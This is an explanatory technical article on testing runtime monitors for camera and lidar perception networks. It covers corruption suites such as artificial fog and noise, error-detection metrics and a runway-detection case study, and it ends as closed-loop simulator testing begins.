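# Testing perception monitors on synthetic corruptions, simulated conditions and generated outliers

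## What a monitor test has to show, and why test data are constructed

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images or the point clouds of a lidar (a laser range scanner), into a description of the surroundings, such as where the lane lines run, which pixels are road, or whether a pedestrian is ahead. A perception monitor is a second component that runs beside the network and, for each input, either accepts the network's output or raises an alarm. The alarm triggers a fallback, a simpler or more cautious behaviour that does not rely on the rejected output. Testing a monitor means measuring how many of the network's errors it catches and how often it raises false alarms. Researchers rarely have enough real errors for this, so they mostly test on inputs they have altered, simulated or generated.

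In a camera-based lane keeper, for example, a network marks the two lane lines in each image, and a controller steers the car between them. When the car enters a fog bank, the contrast between paint and road drops, and at some point the network marks a line where there is none. If that line is off by more than the controller can tolerate, it is a perception error, and the monitor should have raised its alarm by then.

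The vehicle's response to an alarm depends on its fallback. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) proposes that a driver-assistance system first increase the following distance, then hand over to the driver or carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as a controlled stop. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), the alarm switches the vehicle from learned perception to a rule-based detector that works from geometry. A false alarm can be dangerous because fallbacks carry risks of their own. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that a handover is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway.

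In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied the dashboard symbol that shows drivers whether lane keeping assist detects the lane, using 39,800 seconds of difficult real driving in 13 production models. Nobody can say for each second whether the markings were visible, so the researchers inferred this statistically from the symbol, the confidence of a separate windscreen camera, and the driver's steering. By that estimate, the symbol flagged only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. The figure does not measure how well the manufacturers' internal monitors work, because the car's software may register more than the symbol shows, and outsiders cannot inspect it.

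### What monitors read

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by what they observe: the network's input, its internal representations or its output. Many monitors compute a novelty score, also called an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which measures how unlike the training data an input is.

Some monitors use simple image statistics, which can be computed from the input alone. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It computes four values per image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The monitor rejects an image if any of these values falls in the extreme tails of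 the range seen in the training images. Fog removes edges, so the monitor tends to reject foggy images.

An autoencoder also works from the image alone. It is a separate network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. After training on ordinary road scenes, it should rebuild ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly. The novelty score is therefore the reconstruction error, for instance the mean squared difference between the pixels of the original and the copy. However, the images the autoencoder rebuilds well may not be the ones the monitored network handles well.

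Feature-based monitors look inside the perception network, at the vector z of values in one of its late layers. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class of training examples:

d(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c and Σ is the covariance of the features, so differences count for more in directions where training examples vary little. Density methods instead estimate how common similar feature vectors were in training. Box monitors record each feature's range in training and raise an alarm when a new value falls outside it.

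Output monitors use the network's own confidence. For a classifier, the usual score is the highest probability it assigns to any class, and a low value triggers the alarm. For the lane keeper, the score would be the confidence attached to each line. Uncertainty methods run the network several times with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), or run several networks (an ensemble), and use the spread of the answers as the score. These methods take more computing time, and a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

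None of these numbers measures error directly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes barely better than chance, because classifying the training images had not required features that distinguish a dog from a cat.

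### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Fog is an example of covariate shift, in which the look of the scene changes but the things to recognise, such as lane lines, stay the same. Semantic shift is a change in what the scene contains, such as an animal of a kind that never appeared in training, or an overturned truck. Ferreira and colleagues reserve the term for known objects in unfamiliar forms and call unknown classes "novelty", whereas Dario and colleagues use it for both. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), mainstream OOD research concentrates on semantic shift, so many of the scores now being tested in fog were developed to detect unknown objects.

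A shift does not always take the vehicle outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is specified to work. The runway detector's ODD includes only clear daylight, so any fog violates it. A lane keeper's ODD might include light fog but not dense fog. Within the ODD the network ought to work, and an alarm there means losing service that the maker promised.

A monitor can be tested on whether it detects unusual inputs or on whether it detects the network's errors, and the literature often conflates the two tasks. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only detecting errors matters for safety. They illustrate the difference with a classifier of small everyday images, whose accuracy fell from 94% to 80% when they doubled the images' brightness and to 38% when they quadrupled it. All the brightened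 images are unusual, but a monitor that rejected every image at double brightness would discard four correct answers for each error it stopped.

They then simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs by using the true labels (original or out-of-distribution) as its decisions, and counted how many of the network's errors it would stop across 27 test sets and two networks. Even on the sets of unknown classes, where the network cannot be right, the median share of errors stopped was below 93%, because the network also makes mistakes on ordinary images. The perfect detector did worse on covariate shifts and also rejected many correct outputs. When they compared six real monitors, which ones did better depended on the task. A test that scores the wrong task can therefore lead to choosing the wrong monitor, even if its images are flawless.

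### From scores to alarm rates

A score becomes an alarm through a threshold: the monitor rejects every input whose novelty score lies above it. Suppose the target is error detection and the test has n inputs. Let TP be the number of errors that raise an alarm, FN the errors that the monitor lets through, FP the correct outputs that it rejects and TN the correct outputs that it accepts. Then

- true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of errors caught; the miss rate is 1 minus this
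- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of correct outputs rejected

Lowering the threshold raises both the share of errors the monitor flags and the share of correct outputs it flags by mistake. The AUROC summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here an error) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance level. The AUROC does not determine which threshold to use, and it does not depend on how frequent errors are.

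Three further measures do take the frequency into account. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced them as differences in the future safety and mission success of the whole system. For inputs judged one at a time, Dario and colleagues reduce them to counts:

- safety gain = TP / n
- residual hazard = FN / n
- availability cost = FP / n

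Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's own error rate. The runway study shows why it helps to consider all of these together. It compared the image-statistics monitor with a box monitor on 2,212 unaltered test images, and again after adding digital fog. The last two columns of the table below can be calculated from the three before them.

| Images | Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | True positive rate | False positive rate |
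|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Unaltered | Feature boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| Strongest fog | Image statistics | 0.281 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 96% | 94% |
| Strongest fog | Feature boxes | 0.080 | 0.213 | 0.090 | 27% | 13% |

In the strongest fog, the image-statistics monitor leaves almost no hazard because it rejects nearly every image, even though the network is still right on 71% of them. It detects fog very well but barely distinguishes the foggy images the network gets wrong from those it gets right. The box monitor makes this distinction better but misses most of the errors. Dario and colleagues consider heavy rejection acceptable because such conditions are rare in practice. That argument is weaker for a lane keeper in a region with foggy autumns.

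A monitor can also be scored on the harm it prevents, since many errors harm nobody. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency brake relied on a pedestrian detector, injected image faults in 53 runs, and scored one monitor against both detection errors and collisions. It looked good against detection errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But it prevented only half of the collisions and cut the car's running time by 80%, because in this set-up a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

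### Why recorded failures run short

Real drives contain plenty of correct perception outputs, so false alarms are easy to count. Misses are harder to measure because the tester needs field failures, meaning perception errors that occurred in real operation or incidents caused by them.

If a monitor misses a share p of all failures, the probability that it catches n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which this probability equals 5%. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, the bound is about 3/n. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 recorded failures, all of them caught. If the monitor misses one, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 470 recorded failures.

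Drug-safety researchers use the same bound when no trial participant has shown a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that "no events detected" means little unless we know how thoroughly researchers looked, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the bound to each subgroup separately. Both points also apply to monitor tests. If 300 failures divide evenly among fog, glare and snow and the monitor catches them all, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1% for that mixture but 3% for fog alone.

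This calculation depends on the failures being independent. Ten minutes in one fog bank at 30 frames a second produce 18,000 images, but they all come from one road, one camera and one kind of fog. The 39,800 seconds that Yang and colleagues analysed came from 89 routes, and they calculated their uncertainty by resampling routes because neighbouring seconds are strongly correlated. If each route had contributed one independent failure and a monitor had caught them all, the bound on its miss rate would still be 3.4%. Similarly, landing images of one runway resemble each other so closely that Dario and colleagues kept all the images of each runway in either the training set or the validation set.

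Recorded failures also need labels. Somebody has to establish afterwards where the lane line really was, in the images where it is hardest to see. Failures also go out of date, because an error belongs to a particular network. After a software update, the old recordings still serve as inputs, but only those that the new network also gets wrong count towards the 300, and the shortage gets worse as networks improve.

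### Constructed shifts and the claims they could support

Testers make up for the shortage with constructed shifts, which are deliberate changes to the input. Natural shifts, by contrast, are those a real sensor recorded in real conditions. A corruption suite applies a fixed set of digital distortions, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, each at several strengths, to an existing dataset. A simulator renders a road or an airfield under chosen weather and lighting and can let the vehicle drive or fly through it. Generated outliers are abnormal objects, images or feature vectors that the tester pastes in, renders or produces with a generative model.

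The runway study turned its 2,212 images into 33,180 corrupted ones, and its reported error rates imply that the network failed on nearly 14,000 of them. But the corrupted images still show only 79 runways, and any bound computed from them holds for digitally corrupted images of those runways. Adding more copies cannot show whether the bound also holds for images taken through a real windscreen in November weather.

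Constructed test data are the norm. In their survey of safety monitoring, Ferreira and colleagues report that most papers on distributional shift test their monitors by injecting perturbations into test images. Of the fourteen works they cite as examples, six corrupt standard image-classification datasets, three use driving simulators, and five add artificial disturbances to real driving or drone images. To test monitors on unknown objects, researchers usually combine two datasets with no classes in common, or hold back some classes of one dataset during training. One exception to the use of constructed data is a study, mentioned by Guérin and colleagues, that used rainy and snowy footage from YouTube. Ferreira and colleagues also note that results conflict between papers, and that several methods did well in the papers that introduced them but poorly in an independent benchmark.

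A good result on constructed data could support three different claims about how monitors will perform on the road. The most ambitious is that a monitor that catches 95% of the lane keeper's errors in artificial fog will catch about 95% in real fog. That requires the artificial errors to resemble the real ones in kind and in proportion. A more modest claim is that the monitor that performs best on the test will also perform best on the road, whatever the exact figures. The third is that an alarm threshold chosen on constructed data will produce the intended rates of misses and false alarms in service.

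These claims can fail separately. If real fog makes errors equally harder to spot for every monitor, the level drops but the ranking stays the same. If real fog adds the same amount to every novelty score, whether the output is right or wrong, the AUROC within fog does not change, but most scores now exceed the old threshold, so the lane keeper hands over to the driver even in thin fog. A correct ranking is enough for a team choosing between two monitors, but a safety case, the documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough to operate, also requires the level and the threshold to be correct.

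## Running a monitor through an image corruption suite

The easiest way to construct a shift is to alter existing images. A tester applies a function that adds noise, blur or artificial fog to labelled images, then runs the perception network and its monitor on the results. Adding fog to a road image does not move the lane lines, so the original labels still apply, and the tester can use them to check the network's output on every distorted image. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) published the best-known set of such functions in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, where they used it to compare image classifiers.

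### How the suite is built

The suite applies 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each corruption comes in five severities, so every photograph has 75 distorted versions. The corruptions belong to four families:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness
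- digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression

Most of the corruptions imitate problems that occur with real cameras. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, motion blur from a fast-moving camera, and frost from ice crystals on a lens or window. Where possible, the functions also add randomness, so that no two images receive the same fog cloud.

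Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because the score should measure how well a network handles distortions it has not been trained on. They supply four extra corruptions, one per family, for development. Monitor tests need the same rule. If developers tuned a monitor on the suite's fog, a good result on that fog shows only that the monitor recognises the function that generated it.

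The paper defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy when corruptions arrive at roughly their real-world frequencies. Its score, the mean corruption error, instead gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, so elastic stretching counts as much as fog. The score is calculated by summing the classifier's error rates over the five severities of each corruption, dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network, and averaging the 15 ratios. Equal weighting may do little harm in a ranking of classifiers, but the choice of weights can determine the result of a monitor test.

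### What four of the functions do to a picture

The Python library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the suite's code. The table gives its settings for images more than 64 pixels wide, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Corruption | Operation | Strength at severities 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Add an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every colour value, then clip to 0–1 | σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
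| Brightness | Convert to hue, saturation and value, add b to the value, clip, convert back | b = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Fog | Add a random cloud pattern multiplied by a, then rescale | a = 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3 |
| Defocus blur | Replace each pixel with the average over a disc of radius r | r = 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 pixels |

All four alter the finished image. In a real camera, the disturbance occurs before exposure control, noise filtering and compression, which then respond to it.

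Low light makes a real picture dark and grainy, and the grain varies with local brightness. The suite's Gaussian noise adds equal grain everywhere, even to a sunlit scene, and at severity 1 it already shifts a typical pixel value by about 20 of 255 grey levels. This added grain is also independent from pixel to pixel, whereas a camera's processing tends to spread each speck over neighbouring pixels. A monitor that measures the amount of edges reacts strongly to isolated specks because each one is surrounded by an edge.

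Stronger sunlight multiplies the light coming off every surface, and the camera shortens its exposure to compensate. The brightness function adds a constant instead, so black tarmac turns grey. At severity 5, every grey above 0.5 becomes white, so a lane line of brightness 0.9 disappears against pale concrete of brightness 0.6. The function adds no glare, flare or shadows.

Fog is the clearest case of missing physics. If the brightest pixel of the original is 1, the suite computes

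x′ = (x + a·p) / (1 + a)

where x is the original value and p the cloud pattern at that pixel. The contrast of the scene shrinks to 1/(1 + a), which is 40% at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5, and it shrinks by the same factor everywhere. In the standard model of haze, the loss depends on the distance d:

x′ = x·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here A is the brightness of the fog and β is its density. If visibility is 100 metres, meaning that 5% of the contrast remains at that distance, then 74% remains at 10 metres and 22% at 50 metres. In real fog, a lane keeper's camera therefore still records the lane markings just ahead of the car but loses those at the far end of the lane. The suite's fog fades near and far markings equally and overlays irregular patches of cloud.

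The suite also simulates defocus blur too uniformly, applying the same disc-shaped kernel to the whole picture. A badly focused camera blurs near and far objects by different amounts, and many lenses blur the corners more than the centre.

The severity numbers have no fixed physical meaning. Severity 3 of Gaussian noise is σ = 0.18 for large images but 0.08 for images up to 32 pixels wide. Severities 3 and 4 of fog add the same amount of cloud and differ only in its texture. The blur radius is the same for all larger images. At the highest severity, the blur disc is about 21 pixels across, which is 9% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph but only 1% of a 1,920-pixel driving frame. Readers therefore need the parameters and the image size, as well as the severity number, to know how strong the blur was.

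Hendrycks and Dietterich stored their corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs. If the clean images in a monitor test are compressed differently, the monitor may separate the two sets by their compression artefacts rather than by the corruption, so the tester should save both sets in the same way.

### Versions with depth, time and lidar

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the suite to object detection datasets, including the Cityscapes collection of driving images, and released the corruption functions as an installable library. A later version, *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022), adds scene depth, which the original leaves out, so that effects such as fog and blur can change with distance.

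A monitor on a vehicle works on a stream of frames, so changes over time matter. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion set of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. When the picture slowly changed size, one common classifier's prediction had a 15.6% chance of changing between neighbouring frames. For vehicles with several cameras, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) includes faults that remove a camera's images or drop random frames. It also found that motion blur hardly changed the distribution of pixel values but reduced performance significantly, so monitors that use only pixel statistics may miss it. *DRIVE-C* (2026) pairs clean driving clips with degraded copies at controlled severities, so a tester can measure how many frames pass between the start of a fault and the alarm.

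For lidar, the corruption functions have to act on the point cloud, for instance by deleting points or moving them nearer or farther. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023), a paper on lens blur, cites a counterpart of the image suite for 3D object detection, which many vehicles do with lidar.

### The test, step by step

The tester first chooses the corruptions, ideally before seeing any results and from a list of what can happen to the vehicle's camera. The standard 15 corruptions do not cover everything on that list. Huber (*On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems*, Johannes Kepler University Linz, 2024) tested OOD detectors for driving on sensor degradation, lens contamination, bad weather and motion blur. Every method had weaknesses, and altering single pixels, as happens when a sensor ages, notably changed the detectors'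 performance. The standard suite has no corruption that small. Its mildest impulse noise replaces 3% of colour values, about 4,500 in a 224-pixel square image, while a dead pixel affects three.

Next come the severities, and a narrow choice can produce almost any result. At Audi and the Technical University of Munich, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, built a monitor that records the normal range of each neuron in a late layer of an object detector. It counts how many neurons leave their range, and it raises an alarm when the count is unusually high compared with 100 calibration images. They ran it on 100 street scenes with increasing Gaussian noise, reading two different layers:

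| Noise variance | Alarms per 100 images (two layers) |
|---|---|
| None | 3 and 6 |
| 0.02 | 7 and 9 |
| 0.04 | 91 and 92 |
| 0.06 | 100 and 100 |

Testing only at levels 0.04 and 0.06 would give a detection rate above 90%, while testing only at 0.02 would give a rate below 10%, even though the detector found far fewer objects at that level too. Hashemi and colleagues consider 0.02 less critical because the detector still found large objects, but the small objects it misses can include pedestrians. Tests should therefore cover severities from a level the network handles well to one at which it mostly fails. If the corruption is too strong, the labels become doubtful because a person could no longer tell what the picture shows.

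The tester then applies the functions to held-out images, which neither the network nor the monitor was trained on. These images should come from different places than the training images, as well as being different frames.

A classifier's output is easy to label right or wrong, but a lane line can be 5 or 50 centimetres off, so labelling it requires a tolerance. In the runway study, Dario and colleagues accepted a predicted box only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 0.7 of the area the two covered together, where 0.5 is the usual threshold. They counted an image as wrong if it contained a missed runway or a false box. A looser tolerance would have turned some of the errors into correct outputs, and some of the monitors' correct alarms into false ones.

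The threshold has to be set on clean data that is separate from the test data. The street-scene monitor's threshold, for example, is set to give a 5% false alarm rate on clean calibration images. Guérin and colleagues instead gave most of their monitors the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances the share of errors caught against the share of alarms that are correct. This is reasonable for comparing scores, since they were not studying how to choose thresholds. But a vehicle in service has no error labels with which to find that threshold, so these results show what a monitor could achieve with an ideal one.

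Finally, the tester reports the results for each corruption and severity separately. *TASTE* (2026) tested detectors on 19 corruptions of small images and found that performance varied substantially between corruptions, which an average would not show.

### The runway experiment

The runway study follows most of these steps and reports results for every condition. Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways, rendered with Google Earth Studio, and tested it on 2,212 rendered images of 79 other runways. They added five corruptions from the suite (brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and Gaussian noise), each at three severities, to represent weather, lighting and hardware faults.

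For each runway box the detector proposes, the box monitor in this study reads the logits, which are the values in the detector's last layer before its output. The researchers recorded the normal range of these values from correct detections only. Guérin and colleagues had found that this practice raises the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

The table converts the published figures into rates. The bottom row pools all 15 corrupted conditions.

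| Images | Network error rate | Image statistics: errors caught | Image statistics: correct outputs rejected | Feature boxes: errors caught | Feature boxes: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 32% | 100% | 99.7% | 12% | 17% |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |
| Defocus blur, mild | 25% | 30% | 35% | 22% | 11% |
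| Defocus blur, medium | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 15% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| All corrupted | 41% | 82% | 71% | 19% | 17% |

On unaltered images, the image-statistics monitor detects errors about as well as random alarms would. It raises an alarm on 19.1% of images, and the network is wrong on 21% of those (0.041/0.191), compared with 20% of all images. The box monitor's alarms are right 38% of the time.

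The ranking of the two monitors seems to reverse on corrupted images, where the image-statistics monitor catches 82% of the errors and the box monitor 19%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the image-statistics monitor is effective at rejecting corrupted images, as it was designed to do, and that box monitors are limited on such data because they depend on the network that the corruption disturbs. They recommend running the two in series.

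The error counts alone make the image-statistics monitor look better than it is. At the mildest Gaussian noise its residual hazard is 0.000, but it rejects 99.8% of the images (0.319 + 0.679). In seven of the 15 conditions it rejects at least 98%, and a monitor that always raised the alarm would have had the same or slightly better safety gain in those conditions. The monitor still barely distinguishes the images the network gets wrong from those it gets right. It catches more errors because corruption pushes nearly every image past its limits, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. Pooled over all corrupted images, 45% of its alarms are correct, while the network's error rate is 41%.

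The box monitor fails for another reason. It checks the boxes that the detector proposes, so if noise hides the runway so well that the detector proposes none, there is presumably nothing to check and the image passes. The study does not separate missed runways from false boxes, but its figures fit this explanation. In strong noise the box monitor catches only 6% of the errors and rejects 46% of the few correct outputs, apparently because noise has shifted their logits too. In five of the 15 conditions, its alarms are right less often than random alarms.

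Frosted blur shows why separate reporting matters. The function blurs the image slightly, swaps nearby pixels and blurs it again. The image-statistics monitor rejects 19.6% of images at mild severity and 19.4% at medium, about the same as without corruption, while the network's error rate rises from 20% to 27% and then 38.6%. At medium severity the monitor misses 85% of the errors, which leaves a residual hazard of 0.327. The swapped pixels probably restore about as many edges as the blur removes, so the four statistics stay in their usual range. Frosted blur makes up a fifth of the corrupted images but accounts for 60% of all the errors this monitor misses. Running the monitors in series slightly lowers the residual hazard at medium severity, from 0.327 to 0.275.

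The monitor also flagged 19% of the unaltered images. Dario and colleagues give the most extreme 1% of values in each tail as an example of where to set the limits. With four properties and two tails each, those limits would flag at most 8% of images that resemble the training set. One likely cause of the higher rate is that the researchers removed approaches outside the permitted landing angles from the training images but not from the test images. Still, if the thresholds are this far off on clean renderings of new runways, there is little reason to trust them in fog.

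### Which alarms count as correct

The image-statistics monitor looks much better when it is judged on detecting corruption. It flags almost all images with mild noise and only 19% of unaltered ones. But Guérin and colleagues showed that detecting unusual inputs is a different task from detecting errors.

Corruptions also make it hard to define an abnormal image, because brightness and blur increase gradually and the tester has to decide what strength counts as abnormal. By contrast, once the tolerance is set, whether the network's answer is wrong depends only on the answer and the label.

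Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors. A box monitor clearly caught the largest share of the network's errors, but it had no clear lead when they scored the monitors on detecting unusual inputs instead. They advise keeping the unusual images in the test but changing the labels, so that an alarm counts as correct only if the network was wrong. Most published methods can be tested this way without modification.

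Many researchers still score alarms without checking whether the network's output was correct, and their conventions contradict each other. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) measures how well a monitor separates clean from degraded images and states that it does not aim to predict whether individual outputs are correct. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* counts driving images with artificial weather as out-of-distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also holds that detectors should flag covariate shift, since it can make a network unreliable. But *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a "full-spectrum" benchmark in which corrupted images of known classes count as normal. An alarm on a foggy picture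 of a car is therefore correct in some benchmarks and false in another.

A monitor judged only on whether it detects novel images can raise alarms on ordinary images and miss ones that impair the detector. The Audi monitor raised an alarm on all 100 ordinary images from KITTI, a dataset recorded by a car in a German city, and on all 100 from Audi's driving dataset. Hashemi and colleagues count all 200 alarms as correct because the images come from different datasets than the training images. If a carmaker changed its camera supplier, such a monitor might raise an alarm on every frame. Yet the same monitor flagged fewer than 10 of 100 images with noise that already impaired the detector.

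Corruption can also degrade the detection of unknown objects. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the 15 corruptions at severity 5 to images of both known and unknown classes and tested whether detectors could still distinguish them. On ImageNet, the AUROC of ViM, a method that compares features with those of the training set, fell from 0.88 to 0.30. A value that far below 0.5 means that unknown objects usually received lower novelty scores than known ones. The AUROC of a simple method that uses the network's highest class probability fell only from 0.87 to 0.73. With another network and smaller images, ViM's AUROC fell less, from 0.76 to 0.63.

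Lee and colleagues' method adapts to the incoming images and keeps an AUROC of 0.89 on the corrupted ImageNet sets. In their main tests, half the images in every batch are unknown, far more than a vehicle would normally meet. They acknowledge that very unbalanced batches can destabilise the method, but report that it stays reliable with 1% unknown images after a stable start.

### How the test mix changes the score

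Even when outputs are labelled as right or wrong, a monitor that detects only corruption can still score well at detecting errors if the test pools clean and corrupted frames.

Take a monitor that gives every corrupted frame a score of 1 and every clean frame a score of 0. Suppose the network errs on 5% of clean frames and 60% of corrupted ones. Let a be the share of all errors that fall on corrupted frames, and b the share of all correct outputs that do. A randomly chosen error outranks a randomly chosen correct output if the error's frame is corrupted and the other frame is clean, which has probability a(1 − b). Ties count half. Adding these up gives

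AUROC = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

If half the frames are corrupted, errors on corrupted frames make up 0.30 of the test and errors on clean frames 0.025. The share of errors that occur on corrupted frames is therefore a = 0.30/0.325 = 92%. The share of correct predictions that occur on corrupted frames is b = 0.20/0.675 = 30%, and the AUROC is 0.81. If 1% of the frames are corrupted, the AUROC is 0.55.

| Corrupted share of the test | Share of errors on corrupted frames (a) | Share of correct outputs on corrupted frames (b) | AUROC for errors |
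|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.4% | 0.55 |
| 10% | 57% | 4% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 92% | 30% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 99% | 79% | 0.60 |

Every row uses the same network, monitor and corruption, and the rows differ only in how many corrupted copies the tester included. The monitor's AUROC is 0.5 within both the clean frames and the corrupted frames, so under the same conditions it distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones no better than chance.

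The AUROC does not depend on how frequent errors are, as long as the errors and the correct outputs each keep the same distribution of scores. Adding corrupted frames changes where the errors come from, which changes both distributions, so the AUROC can change too.

The proportion of corrupted frames can change which monitor scores higher. A hypothetical second monitor does not respond to corruption but has an AUROC of 0.70 for detecting errors on any mixture of frames. It scores lower than the corruption detector when half the frames are corrupted and clearly higher when 1% are. A lane keeper that meets fog on 1% of its frames would therefore be better off with the second monitor.

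Reporting results separately for each condition avoids the problem. A team that needs a single figure has to weight the conditions by how often it expects them on the road, as in the original definition of corruption robustness.

### Whether a monitor may reject everything that is corrupted

Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rates because they consider such corruptions rare.

The arithmetic supports them on availability. Suppose 1% of landing images had mild Gaussian noise and the rest were clean. Rejecting nearly all the noisy ones would lower availability by 0.01 × 0.679, or about 0.7% of all images. False alarms on clean images would lower it by about 15%.

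But rarity shrinks the benefit in the same proportion. In this mixture the monitor would catch about 22% of all errors while rejecting 20% of all images, hardly better than rejecting images at random. Catching every error in the noisy images would barely affect the total. If corruption is rare enough to excuse the false alarms, it is also too rare for results on corrupted images to be a good measure of the monitor's overall value, and the result on clean images matters most. A team could still justify the false alarms if it showed that errors under corruption are much more dangerous than ordinary ones.

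Another problem with the argument is that corrupted frames cluster in time. Fog lasts for hours, and a scratched lens stays scratched until someone replaces it. A driver who is on the road for 400 hours a year, 1% of them in fog, loses lane keeping for four hours, probably on a few autumn mornings in a row. Even mild corruptions, which are likely to be the common ones, cause many of the alarms. The weakest of the three brightness changes makes the image-statistics monitor reject 81% of the runway images, although the network is right on 72% of them.

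As networks improve, the policy rejects more images that the network would have handled correctly. Li and colleagues point out that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to covariate shifts, so that they keep working when the look of a scene changes. The image-statistics monitor does not depend on the network. In the strongest fog it rejects 95% of the images, while the network errs on 29%. If retraining cut those errors to 10%, the monitor would still reject the same images, and the passengers would gain almost nothing from the improvement. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors still leave availability too low for safety-critical use.

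Rejecting every image with a given condition is easiest to defend when the operational design domain excludes that condition. The runway detector's specification excludes fog above a set limit, so an alarm in thicker fog is right even if the detector finds the runway. A test of these alarms should label images by whether the fog exceeds the limit, and should count alarms in lighter haze as false. The specification sets no limit for sensor noise or a frosted lens, so for those corruptions an alarm is right only if the detector's output is wrong.

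## Testing monitors under simulated weather and lighting

Adding fog to a still image tests one output at a time, and a wrong output doesn't affect later images. In a driving simulator, the output steers the car, which determines what the camera records next. Errors can build up in this arrangement, called a closed loop. If a lane keeper's heading is one degree off at 50 km/h and nothing corrects it, the car drifts sideways by 24 centimetres a second and is about a metre off course after four seconds. Errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel out.

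A steering network's score on recorded images predicts its driving poorly. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They compared the networks' steering errors on recorded images with their success at reaching a destination. Among the better-scoring half, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39 when the images came from one forward camera. Two networks had similar errors on recorded images, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed made a large steering mistake in a bend, but this mistake barely affected its average error.

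A simulated failure also has a timestamp, so the tester can measure how early the monitor warned. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses event recall and lead time for this. Event recall is the share of failures with at least one alarm in the two seconds before them. Lead time is the number of seconds from the alarm to the failure, and a missed failure counts as zero. A car at 50 km/h needs about 1.7 seconds to stop under hard braking, so an alarm half a second before a collision raises event recall but comes too late to stop the car.

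### SelfOracle

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) introduced a monitor called SelfOracle and the form of test that many later studies adopted. The public driving datasets the researchers considered contained no crashes, so they used a free simulator from Udacity, an online education company, and added changeable weather and automatic crash detection.

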